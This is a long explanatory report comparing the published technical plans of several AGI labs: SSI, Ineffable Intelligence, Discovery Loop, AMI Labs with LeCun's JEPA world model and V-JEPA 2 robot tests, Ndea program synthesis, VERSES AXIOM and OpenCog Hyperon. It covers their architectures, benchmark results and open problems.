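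Akyürek's and Tandon's teams both started again from the original weights for each new puzzle or document. Sutskever's 15-year-old would have to keep what it learned for months, but neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He points to the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm, which keeps resetting a few little-used units in the network. But his team's 2024 *Nature* paper on the algorithm was mainly about a different problem, in which networks lose the ability to learn anything new.

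If SSI has built such a model, its promise to keep safety ahead becomes harder to fulfil. A company normally tests a model and then releases the same weights. If the weights change after release, people use a version that nobody has tested. The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev gave Globes a similar warning, that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways. Confirming the rumour would reveal little about SSI's architecture, since Tandon and colleagues used a nearly standard transformer.

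### Ineffable Intelligence and the "Era of Experience"

David Silver also wants systems that never stop learning, but he has published much more about how they might do it. He was central to AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was registered in November 2025 and aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (quoted in The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). It raised $1.1 billion in its seed round. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 investors valued the company at $5 billion and it planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. It will run them on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver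 puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

Ineffable has not published an architecture. The nearest thing to a plan is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a paper Silver wrote with Sutton in April 2025, while Silver was still at DeepMind. It shows his thinking shortly before he founded Ineffable, but the company has not committed to any of it. Sutton has since co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab.

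Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human text will not take AI much beyond what people already know. Their early example of an alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in a similar way from the world at large, in a loop with three parts.

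The agent acts in its environment and observes what happens. It might use a computer as a person does, call other programs, or control laboratory instruments. Its actions and observations form one continuous stream that could last for years, whereas a chatbot usually starts afresh with each conversation.

Grounded reward scores an agent on the measured consequences of its actions in the world. People who rate a model's answers usually do so before anyone has acted on them, so the model cannot discover a good idea that its raters fail to recognise. A fitness agent's reward would instead come from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor's from exam results. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine these signals into a single reward based on the user's goal, and adjust the mixture if the user is unhappy with the results.

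The agent improves through reinforcement learning on these rewards. It also builds a world model that predicts the results of its actions, so it can compare plans before trying them. A fitness agent might predict how suggesting that the user join a gym would affect their heart rate.

The authors are frank that parts of this are missing. They say that researchers need better ways to explore, to build world models, to plan over long periods and to estimate the value of actions when the stream has not ended. The last of these is harder than it might appear. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards:

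G_t = r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + γ²r_{t+3} + …

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If a tutor takes one step a day and γ is 0.99, an exam result a year away counts for about 2.6% as much as one tomorrow. Raising γ gives later rewards more weight, but then hundreds of lessons could have contributed to each result, and the agent has to work out which ones helped.

Silver and Sutton don't specify a network, its size, or how much computation it would need. They don't say how much human data the agent should start from, which matters for a company whose founder compares human data to a fossil fuel. They report no new experiment in which an agent completes the whole loop outside a well-defined domain. They concede that adjusting the reward does not guarantee that the agent will do what people want.

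The largest gap is between games and everything else. In Go, a program can work out from the rules exactly what each move does and who has won, and it can play millions of games against itself. A proof checker is nearly as convenient. But a person's health changes slowly and for many reasons, and nobody can replay the same year with different advice. Simulators might supply more experience, but according to Sequoia Capital, Sutton now argues that the world is far more complex than any simulator and calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". The paper notes that physical experience takes time, and presents this as a welcome possible brake on AI's progress. This delay also slows Ineffable's progress, at least in fields where running many copies of an agent cannot make up for waiting.

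### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop chose an easier starting point, machine learning research. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded the company in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. It wants to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, examining the results and refining the approach, which researchers now carry out largely by hand. It will use the results to improve its own systems, then move on to other sciences. The company believes its method will work for any such loop "with measurable outcomes". FutureSearch asks whether Discovery Loop is an AGI company, and the company's website describes its aim as solving important problems.

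Machine learning suits the method because a program can score many experiments within hours. The company also hopes to work on better medicines, where the outcome that matters may take years to measure. It expects to run thousands of experiments in parallel, which saves time only when the experiments do not depend on each other's results.

Discovery Loop is less clear about whose models it will use. It says only that it will use "frontier AI models". FutureSearch reads this as a plan to run other companies' models, with Google as investor and cloud partner. But Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that agents are already working to improve "our models", so the company must be training or adapting some of its own. He doesn't say whether the agents run on those models. If they run on Google's, Discovery Loop's progress depends partly on an architecture that Google hasn't published either.

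Dean announced in December that the company had raised $1.2 billion, had a team of 43 and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He did not say how many of the loops improved anything, or by how much. He also claimed that his team produces at least ten times as much per person as it has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. Anthropic reported that AI had a much smaller effect on its own pace of development. Both claims could be true, because pace of development is different from output per person, but they can't be compared unless Dean says what he counted.

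### How the three compare with a plan

The table sets the three companies against the four requirements for a technical plan. The entries for Ineffable come from Silver and Sutton's paper.

| | Unsolved problems named | Order of work | Measure of progress | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Poor generalisation; learning after deployment | None | None | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Exploration, world models, long-term planning, valuing actions in unfinished streams | None | Reward on each task, but no overall scale | None |
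| Discovery Loop | Slow, manual experiments | Machine learning, then its own systems, then other sciences | Number of loops; productivity by unnamed metrics | None |

Ineffable's founder has named the most problems, and only Discovery Loop has given an order for its work. Neither has said how long a step should take, so what they have published doesn't imply a date. The same is true of SSI's Sutskever, although he gave Patel a range of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person.

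The companies could fill in most of the missing entries in this table without revealing their architectures. SSI could choose a task new to its system and report how many examples the system and people each need to learn it. If SSI repeated the test every six months, outsiders could see whether the gap between the two, which Sutskever considers fundamental, was closing.

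## The world-model design published by Yann LeCun and pursued by AMI Labs

Yann LeCun published the design behind his company more than three years before he founded it. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion in seed funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

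LeCun considers large language models a dead end, a view he explained again at a conference covered in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He wants to build AI around a world model, the component that Silver and Sutton's agents would use to compare plans before acting. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driving software remains less reliable after millions of practice runs. He suspects that the teenager needs so little practice because they already know a great deal about how the world works, mostly from watching it. He says that almost all the ideas in the paper are old and that he is offering a way to assemble them.

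### One decision, module by module

The design has six modules: configurator, perception, world model, cost, actor and short-term memory. VentureBeat illustrates the configurator with an agent that has to drive in a nail but has no hammer. Here is roughly how the whole design would handle that decision.

1. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Perception should look for heavy, solid objects, for example, and the cost module should check whether an object is close and easy to hold.
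2. The perception module turns the camera image into a list of numbers, s[0], that describes the relevant parts of the scene, including the nail, a mug and a stone.
3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as picking up the mug and hitting the nail with it.
4. The world model predicts the state after each action from the state before it: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
5. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, and the agent adds the numbers up.
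6. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total. If the predicted costs are 1, 1 and 8 for the mug, which breaks, and 2, 1 and 0 for the stone, the stone wins by 3 to 10.
7. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, then looks again and repeats the process. The short-term memory keeps the states and their costs.

LeCun's insistence on differentiable modules matters in step 6. In a differentiable system, the actor can calculate how a slightly harder swing would change the total cost and adjust the swing accordingly. It can't do this when choosing between two separate objects, so it has to search through the options instead.

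The cost of a state has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a prediction of future intrinsic cost. Designers fix the intrinsic cost in advance to cover things like damage, low battery or, in LeCun's more ambitious examples, the pain of nearby people. A network called the critic learns from the short-term memory to make the prediction, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything to the end.

Control engineers have used much the same loop, called model-predictive control, for decades, but they wrote the model and cost function themselves. LeCun wants the agent to learn the model and part of the cost. He calls this slow planning process Mode-2. In Mode-1, a policy network goes directly from the perceived state to an action. The agent can train this network on the plans it found in Mode-2, so that it can later do the same tasks without planning.

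### What JEPA predicts

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that more than half of LeCun's paper is about the world model. LeCun proposes building it with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a description of the future that can leave out details such as individual leaves on a tree. An obvious alternative is to train a network to generate the next frames of a video, but he objects that nobody can predict every leaf or every ripple on a pond, and that a network would waste enormous resources trying.

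Let x be the visible input, such as a video up to now, and y the target, such as the next few seconds. One encoder turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then tries to work out s_y from s_x, with some help from an extra variable z. Training adjusts the encoders and the predictor to minimise the distance D between the prediction and the target:

D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

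The variable z represents information about the outcome that is missing from x. In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road. The description s_x might include the car's position and speed, but nothing in the video shows which way it will turn, so z can be 0 for left and 1 for right. In training, the system uses whichever value brings the prediction closer to what happened, and when it plans, it can try both values.

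The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. With two possibilities at each step, 20 steps have more than a million possible futures, so the agent has to decide which ones to explore. The information in z must also be limited, because if z were as long as s_y, the predictor could ignore the video and copy the answer from z.

### Collapse and its remedies

A JEPA can also minimise the distance without learning anything. Suppose the encoders describe each clip of a rolling ball with a single number. Useful encoders would give the ball's position. Given a clip with the ball at 2, the predictor might predict 4 when the ball reaches 5, an error of 1. If the encoders instead give 7 for every clip, the predictor only has to output 7, and the error is always 0. Training that only minimises the error therefore favours the useless encoders.

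Researchers call this collapse. It would also ruin planning, because the predicted result of every action would be 7, the same as the goal, so every action would appear to reach the goal. A network that predicts pixels doesn't have this problem, because it can't change the pixels it has to predict.

One remedy is to change the target slowly. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, keep two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts the copy that reads x, with weights θ, while the copy that reads y, with weights θ̄, only follows it:

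θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

If m is 0.999, the target copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the other copy at each step. Training can no longer reduce the error by directly making the target easier to predict. But encoders that always give 7 would still have an error of 0, so the loss doesn't rule them out. The method works in practice and needs careful tuning.

VICReg, which LeCun favoured in 2022, adds two penalties instead. The system encodes a batch of clips and measures how much each number in the description varies across the batch. The variance penalty rises if a number varies too little, so the encoder is now penalised for always producing 7. With two numbers per clip, however, it could still produce (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), where the second number adds no information. The covariance penalty discourages this by pushing the correlation between different numbers towards zero.

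It does not detect every form of repetition. In the batch (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 4), the second number is the square of the first, yet the covariance between them is zero.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the search for safeguards to Whac-A-Mole and proposes a single stronger condition. Across many inputs, the descriptions should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped profile from every direction. Constant descriptions form a point, repeated numbers form a line, and the squares form a curve, so all three fail the condition.

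The regulariser, SIGReg, projects the cloud of embeddings onto many random directions and measures how far each one-dimensional profile departs from a bell curve, because testing the cloud's shape directly in hundreds of dimensions would take far too much data. Training minimises this departure together with the prediction error, and a single setting balances the two. The code is about 50 lines long, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of samples and dimensions.

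Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for descriptions with a given overall spread, the Gaussian is the best shape when nobody knows what the descriptions will be used for. The proof covers simple methods of reading an answer out of a description, such as a linear classifier. A linear classifier on top of their frozen encoder identified 79% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. The researchers trained stable models across more than 60 architectures, which is good evidence that the method needs less tuning than its predecessors.

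Planning is harder than reading out a label, though. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first mathematical bound on how far errors in a JEPA's training can worsen the plans made with it.

Collapse also occurs in a subtler form, in which the encoder describes the still background well but drops the moving objects. This can happen when a robot's actions change only a small part of the picture, because the prediction error stays low as long as most of the picture is easy to predict. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) addresses this with an inverse-dynamics loss, which also trains the system to work out from the descriptions which action the robot took. The system cannot do this if the encoder has dropped the robot's pusher. The loss restored planning in the small models, but in larger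 encoders it recovered the missing information without yet improving planning. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) instead ties the descriptions to physical measurements. Four years after LeCun's paper, researchers are still working on the problem he put at the centre of training a JEPA.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta had tested part of the design on robots before AMI existed. They trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages, the first on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network, whose encoder had up to a billion parameters, to predict the description of the hidden parts. This stage involved no robot, so the network learned how things move but not what its own actions would do.

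For the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the encoder's description of the next frame from the frames so far and a proposed movement. The videos had no labels for the task or for whether the robot had succeeded.

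The researchers give the robot a goal by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The planner tries 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and measures how far that result is from the description of the photograph. It then samples new movements close to the best ones and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all, before the arm moves. This is a simple version of LeCun's Mode-2 in which the planner minimizes only the distance from the goal.

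Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Octo was trained on over a million recordings, while V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000 robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
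| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar room after so little robot training, but with only 20 trials per task, luck could have affected them a lot. For example, the model did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

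The extra help in the longer task might also explain this. The researchers gave the robot three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. They also set the number of movements for each photograph in advance, at 4, 10 and 4, so people had already divided the task into parts. Without the intermediate photographs, the robot would have had to look much further ahead, which Assran and colleagues list as an open problem. Prediction errors build up with each step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. In the published timing test, the planner looked only one movement ahead.

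Planning took 16 seconds per movement, or nearly five minutes for the 18 movements of a pick-and-place task. With Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, each movement took 4 minutes and the robot never completed the task. This result supports LeCun's argument against predicting pixels, but the same researchers adapted Cosmos for the robot, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. A team that specialised in Cosmos might have done better.

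The robot was also sensitive to where the camera stood. The researchers tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked.

Training on 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1 percentage point, and roughly tripling the encoder's size added another 1.5 points. These gains are small, and nobody knows how much higher accuracy would have to be for a robot to clear a table.

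### What AMI Labs has added

When AMI announced its funding in March 2026, it had no product or research results under its own name, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and that people should not expect a product within three months. Its staff included people who had built the earlier systems, such as Michael Rabbat, one of the two contacts listed for V-JEPA 2, who became AMI's vice president for world models.

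In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who joined AMI also published VL-JEPA, which applies the design to images and language together. VL-JEPA predicts a numerical representation of the answer and converts it into words only when necessary, instead of producing the answer word by word as ordinary models of this kind do. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT does not consider the accuracy remarkable in itself, and the saving in computation is the stronger result. These results provide little evidence about planning, which is what AMI needs a world model for.

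AMI said it would prioritize releasing open-source code, Financial Express reported. But Rabbat told a conference in September 2026 that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Withholding product plans matters less for judging the technology than it would at SSI, because anyone can build on LeCun's paper and Meta's code for V-JEPA 2.

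Several research projects have done so. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a world model and a policy together on one encoder, using LeJEPA's Gaussian condition to prevent collapse. The system can act directly on what it sees or use the world model to improve its initial choice of action, much like LeCun's two modes. In a follow-up, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), planning improved average performance across the tasks, but it was slow and someone still had to supply the goal. The researchers had not yet tested the system on real-world data.

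The deepest criticism concerns uncertainty. In 2022, LeCun called how a world model could represent several possible futures an essential question, and his answer was the variable z. V-JEPA 2-AC has no such variable and makes a single prediction for each movement. Another version of JEPA does predict a range of futures, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, researchers have so far verified it only in theory and in toy experiments. One prediction can be enough for a robot arm moving a cup across an empty table, but a car at a junction needs to account for several possible futures.

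AMI also has competitors that predict pixels, which LeCun says one shouldn't do. World Labs, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, released a model that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video and keeps improving with more computing power. This doesn't refute LeCun, because a convincing video need not correctly predict what a robot's movement will do. But it makes generating pixels look less hopeless than he suggested, and if generation becomes efficient enough, JEPA's speed advantage will matter less.

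### Which parts work

The table compares the 2022 design with what researchers had built by late 2026.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Perception | Works, as in V-JEPA 2 |
| World model: next step | Works for simple tasks with a robot arm |
| World model: several possible futures | Theory and toy experiments |
| World model: several time scales | Early demonstrations |
| Actor | Works, but planning is slow |
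| Cost | Distance from a given goal works; the full combination of intrinsic cost and critic is a proposal |
| Short-term memory | V-JEPA 2-AC uses recent frames; a lasting memory of the world's state is a proposal |
| Configurator | Proposal |

Planning over several time scales is probably the most important missing part. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video at four frames a second, so each movement covers about a quarter of a second. A half-hour commute, one of LeCun's examples, would take 7,200 movements. People instead decide to drive to the station and catch a train, and work out how to get through the front door when they reach it.

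LeCun proposes to copy this with a hierarchical JEPA (H-JEPA). A lower level predicts the near future in detail, and a higher level predicts further ahead in less detail. The higher level's "actions" are conditions for the lower level to meet, such as being at the station by eight. In 2022 he called hierarchical planning largely unsolved and asked whether an H-JEPA could be trained from video. There has been some progress since. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, cites work by Zhang and colleagues that shows the potential of hierarchical planning with world models, though this is still far from planning a commute.

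The configurator is even less developed. It is supposed to divide a new task into sub-goals, but LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and says he doesn't know how it could learn to do this. In the experiments so far, people have done this job. Assran and colleagues chose the three photographs. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, the robot followed a series of written instructions, one for each stage of a push, and detected when to move on to the next. The researchers suggest that a language model could write the instructions. If that worked, AMI would have a configurator sooner, but one that depends on the kind of model LeCun considers a dead end.

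The paper doesn't resolve a problem with the intrinsic cost. LeCun wants this cost to be unchangeable so that the agent can't drift into bad behaviour, but it is computed from the output of the perception module, which learns. Suppose the designers write a fixed rule that a certain pattern of numbers in that output means a person is in pain. If further training changes how the module represents people, the rule no longer detects pain.

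### What the plan would need before it could support a date

LeCun names his unsolved problems more fully than SSI, Ineffable Intelligence or Discovery Loop do. His paper has a section on what is missing, from the choice of method for limiting z to the configurator. He puts the H-JEPA question first among them but doesn't rank the rest. He doesn't say how to measure progress on the whole system or what result would make him give up the design. In 2022 he expected that overcoming the obstacles would "probably take many years". AMI has since said it will build a "universal world model" as the basis for general intelligence, but LeCun gave no definite date for even its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

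A useful measure would be the longest task that a robot can complete from a single photograph of the final result. V-JEPA 2-AC needed two extra photographs for a task of 18 movements. AMI could publish this length at regular intervals, using the same tasks and success rate each time, much as METR does for language models on software tasks. AMI could also state in advance which results would count against H-JEPA, such as a two-level model doing no better than a one-level model with the same data and computing power.

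Even a steady trend in that measure would help estimate only when the planning part of the design will be ready. The configurator has no trend to extrapolate yet, because nobody has shown a version that learns to set its own sub-goals. Outsiders would have to guess how long that will take even if AMI published its full architecture.

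## Other published designs: program synthesis, active inference and cognitive architectures

François Chollet and Mike Knoop want to search among possible computer programs, much as V-JEPA 2's planner searches among possible movements of a robot arm. Chollet created ARC, the visual puzzles on which Akyürek's team tried test-time training, and Knoop co-founded the software company Zapier. In January 2025 they launched a lab called Ndea to pursue the idea, claiming only a small but real chance of a breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*.

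AXIOM, from the company VERSES, and two open-source projects, OpenCog Hyperon and the Thousand Brains Project, also start from something other than a large language model. All three have published more of their designs than Ndea has.

### Searching for programs at Ndea

Program synthesis is the search for a program that turns each input in a set of examples into its matching output. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the input is the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and the output is 15. One program that does this will sort the list, add 1 to every number, keep the numbers above 3, and add them up.

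The difficulty is the number of possible programs. Suppose a language has 20 operations and a problem needs six of them in the right order. With 20 choices at each step, an exhaustive search would have to test 20⁶, or 64 million, programs of that length. A seventh step raises this to 1.28 billion.

A neural network trained on solved problems can rank the operations based on the examples. If the search tries only the five most likely at each step, 5⁶ = 15,625 programs remain, about 4,000 times fewer. But the search may discard the right answer. If the correct operation is among the top five 95% of the time, the probability that the search keeps all six correct operations is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

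A library of reusable pieces also helps by making the program shorter. Suppose the system has named five useful pairs of operations, and the program it needs consists of three such pairs. The language now has 25 operations, but the program has three steps, so there are 25³ = 15,625 candidates even without a network. A network that keeps the best five of the 25 operations at each step would leave 125.

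Chollet's proposed design combines deep learning with symbolic search, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Deep learning extracts reusable abstractions from large amounts of data and stores them in a library. For each new problem, a network suggests promising pieces, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. The system adds any new abstractions it discovers to the library, which should shorten later searches.

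The general approach has worked well on small problems. DeepCoder, a 2017 system in which a network predicted which operations a program would need, was about ten times faster than unguided search, according to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025). Language models can also guide the search. On one set of tasks in *Narcissus* (2026), a language model's programs solved 13%, counting only programs valid in the language the search used. A search guided by the model's programs solved about three times as many tasks, because even the incorrect programs contained useful fragments.

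Chollet also wants the shortest program that explains the data, on the principle that short explanations are more likely to hold for new cases. This is sensible, but it can select the wrong program when there are few examples. "Add up the list, then add 1" also turns [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] into 15, and takes only two steps. A second example, such as [5, 5], would distinguish the two programs, since the longer one gives 12 and the shorter one 11.

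### What Ndea has and hasn't published

The Neural Language Interpreter, described in a paper by Macfarlane and colleagues, is the closest thing to a published Ndea system. One of the paper's four authors, Clément Bonnet, works at Ndea, and the others are at universities. All four thank Chollet for early conversations. The system learns its own programming language. An encoder reads the examples and writes a program in tokens that have no meaning before training, and a second network executes the program one token at a time. Training adjusts both networks until the outputs are correct, with a penalty for using many different tokens.

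One task was to shift a list left by one to five places. The network learned to use token 231 for a shift of one place and token 476 for a shift of two. The researchers then tested it on shifts of six to ten places, which were not in its training data. Its first attempts scored 0%, but it scored 99% when it used gradient descent to revise its program to fit the examples. For a shift of eight places, it found a program made of four single shifts and two double ones. On a harder test, which required combining operations it had learned separately, it scored 91%, while no rival method scored above 29%.

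These are lists of 20 items, so the result is a long way from general intelligence. Each token stands for one fixed operation, so the language can't express "shift by k", and it has no "if". Macfarlane and colleagues also name the computation needed for the search as a main bottleneck. In Macfarlane and Bonnet's earlier *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024), searching doubled their system's accuracy on unfamiliar ARC puzzles but took 10,000 times as much computation.

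The Neural Language Interpreter may not be a preview of what Ndea is building, either. It relies on gradient descent throughout, which Chollet wants to replace with "symbolic descent", according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview with him. Ndea hasn't published how symbolic descent works. Y Combinator's *Ndea*, the start-up investor's profile of the company, lists a team of 15 and promises a "unified architecture" but doesn't describe one. The company's podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, discusses academic papers on program synthesis in some depth, including one by Céline Hocquette, who now works at Ndea, and one about DreamCoder, a 2021 system that builds up a library much as Chollet proposes. The podcast shows what interests Ndea's staff but doesn't reveal which of these ideas they use.

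In the same interview, Chollet reportedly predicted AGI by about 2030 and gave his own approach a 10–15% chance of success. If the summary is accurate, his 2030 forecast must rest mostly on other people's methods and depend little on Ndea's undisclosed architecture.

Chollet's case against those other methods has become weaker. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, October 2024) argued that deep learning was not enough to beat ARC. Two months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% at $200 per task. Chollet had said a system would need to adapt to new problems, and he counts such reasoning as a way of doing so. But OpenAI has not disclosed any symbolic search in o3, so his claim that systems must adapt has held up better than his proposal to add program synthesis.

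### AXIOM and its expanding model of a game

VERSES builds on active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An active inference agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce its uncertainty. VERSES researchers used the theory to build a game-playing system, which they published with its code in *AXIOM* (2025).

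AXIOM takes in a game's colour image one frame at a time, along with the points it has just won or lost, and outputs a move. It uses four mixture models and no neural network. A mixture model explains data as a set of overlapping clusters. For example, it could describe the heights of everyone in a primary school with one bell curve for the children and another for the teachers.

For example, in a game where the player slides a paddle under a falling ball, the first model groups pixels by colour and position, so a patch of white pixels becomes one object and a blue patch another. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third stores simple motions, such as falling or moving left, as linear rules that compute an object's next state from its present one. The fourth uses an object's type, its distance from the nearest other object and the player's move to predict which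 motion comes next and whether the player wins or loses points. It can learn, for instance, that a falling ball close to the paddle is about to bounce.

All four models add clusters by the same rule. For each new observation y, AXIOM finds the existing cluster that explains it best and creates a new one if, roughly,

p(y | best cluster) < α · p₀(y)

Here p₀(y) is how well an empty cluster would explain the observation, and α sets how readily the model grows. If p₀(y) is 0.05 and α is 0.1, the bar is 0.005. An observation to which the best cluster gives 0.02 joins that cluster, while one that gets 0.001 starts its own. (AXIOM actually compares expected logarithms, but the logic is the same.)

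This lets AXIOM learn from a single event, but it also leaves many clusters that are too specific. If the player loses a point when the ball hits the floor on the left, and another when it hits the floor on the right, AXIOM may store two unrelated facts. So every 500 frames, it samples up to 2,000 pairs of clusters in the fourth model and tries merging them. It keeps a merger only if the simpler model scores better at predicting points and motions. After enough mergers, it predicts a lost point wherever the ball hits the floor.

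To choose a move, AXIOM simulates many sequences of actions and scores each one by its expected points plus its expected information gain.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each game from scratch. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs, and includes results for versions of AXIOM with parts removed.

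| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
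| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM had the best average of the three systems in six games, with large leads on Gold and Hunt. By the researchers' own figures, it trailed both rivals on Cross and Drive, although they write that it did as well as or better than both in every game. It had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3.

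The last two columns help to explain AXIOM's success. Merging matters a great deal on Gold and Hunt, where the player has to generalise across the screen. The information-gain term, which comes most directly from active inference, looks much less useful. Without it, AXIOM's average rose in eight of the ten games. Most of these differences are modest compared with the variation between runs, but those on Cross and Drive are large. The researchers' explanation is that the term leads AXIOM into situations that are informative but lose it points. On this evidence, AXIOM learns quickly mainly because it represents the world as objects.

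VERSES designed AXIOM to find objects by colour, and it also designed the games, whose single-coloured shapes suit that method. When the researchers changed the colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the familiar objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Its first model would presumably fail on a photograph of a street, where one car has many colours and two cars may share one. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they want future versions to discover them from data, which should let AXIOM play harder games such as Atari's and Minecraft.

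VERSES released the games and the code, so anyone can rerun the comparison, much as outsiders did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another small published design.

### OpenCog Hyperon and its shared store of knowledge

AXIOM has four parts that do closely related jobs, while OpenCog Hyperon is meant to combine many different kinds of reasoning and is much harder to test. Ben Goertzel and colleagues present it in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) as a design for AGI "at the human level and beyond". They argue that human-level intelligence has too many interdependent dimensions for a simple architecture, and they count any system centred on a language model as simple.

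Hyperon's parts communicate through a shared store called the Atomspace, a large graph that holds facts, goals, perceptions and programs. Programmers write for it in a language called MeTTa, whose basic operation is to find a pattern in the graph and act on the matches. Suppose the graph contains "Ann is a parent of Bob" and "Bob is a parent of Cat". A MeTTa rule can look for any x, y and z where x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, and add that x is a grandparent of z. Here it would add "Ann is a grandparent of Cat". The rule is stored in the same graph as the facts, so other programs can find it, combine it with other rules or rewrite it. In principle, the system could improve its own methods of reasoning this way.

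Most real knowledge is uncertain, and for this Hyperon has probabilistic logic networks. Suppose 90% of a factory's robots run on batteries, and 80% of all battery-powered machines are quiet. How many of the robots are quiet? The basic deduction formula is

s_AC = s_AB · s_BC + (1 − s_AB) · (s_C − s_B · s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

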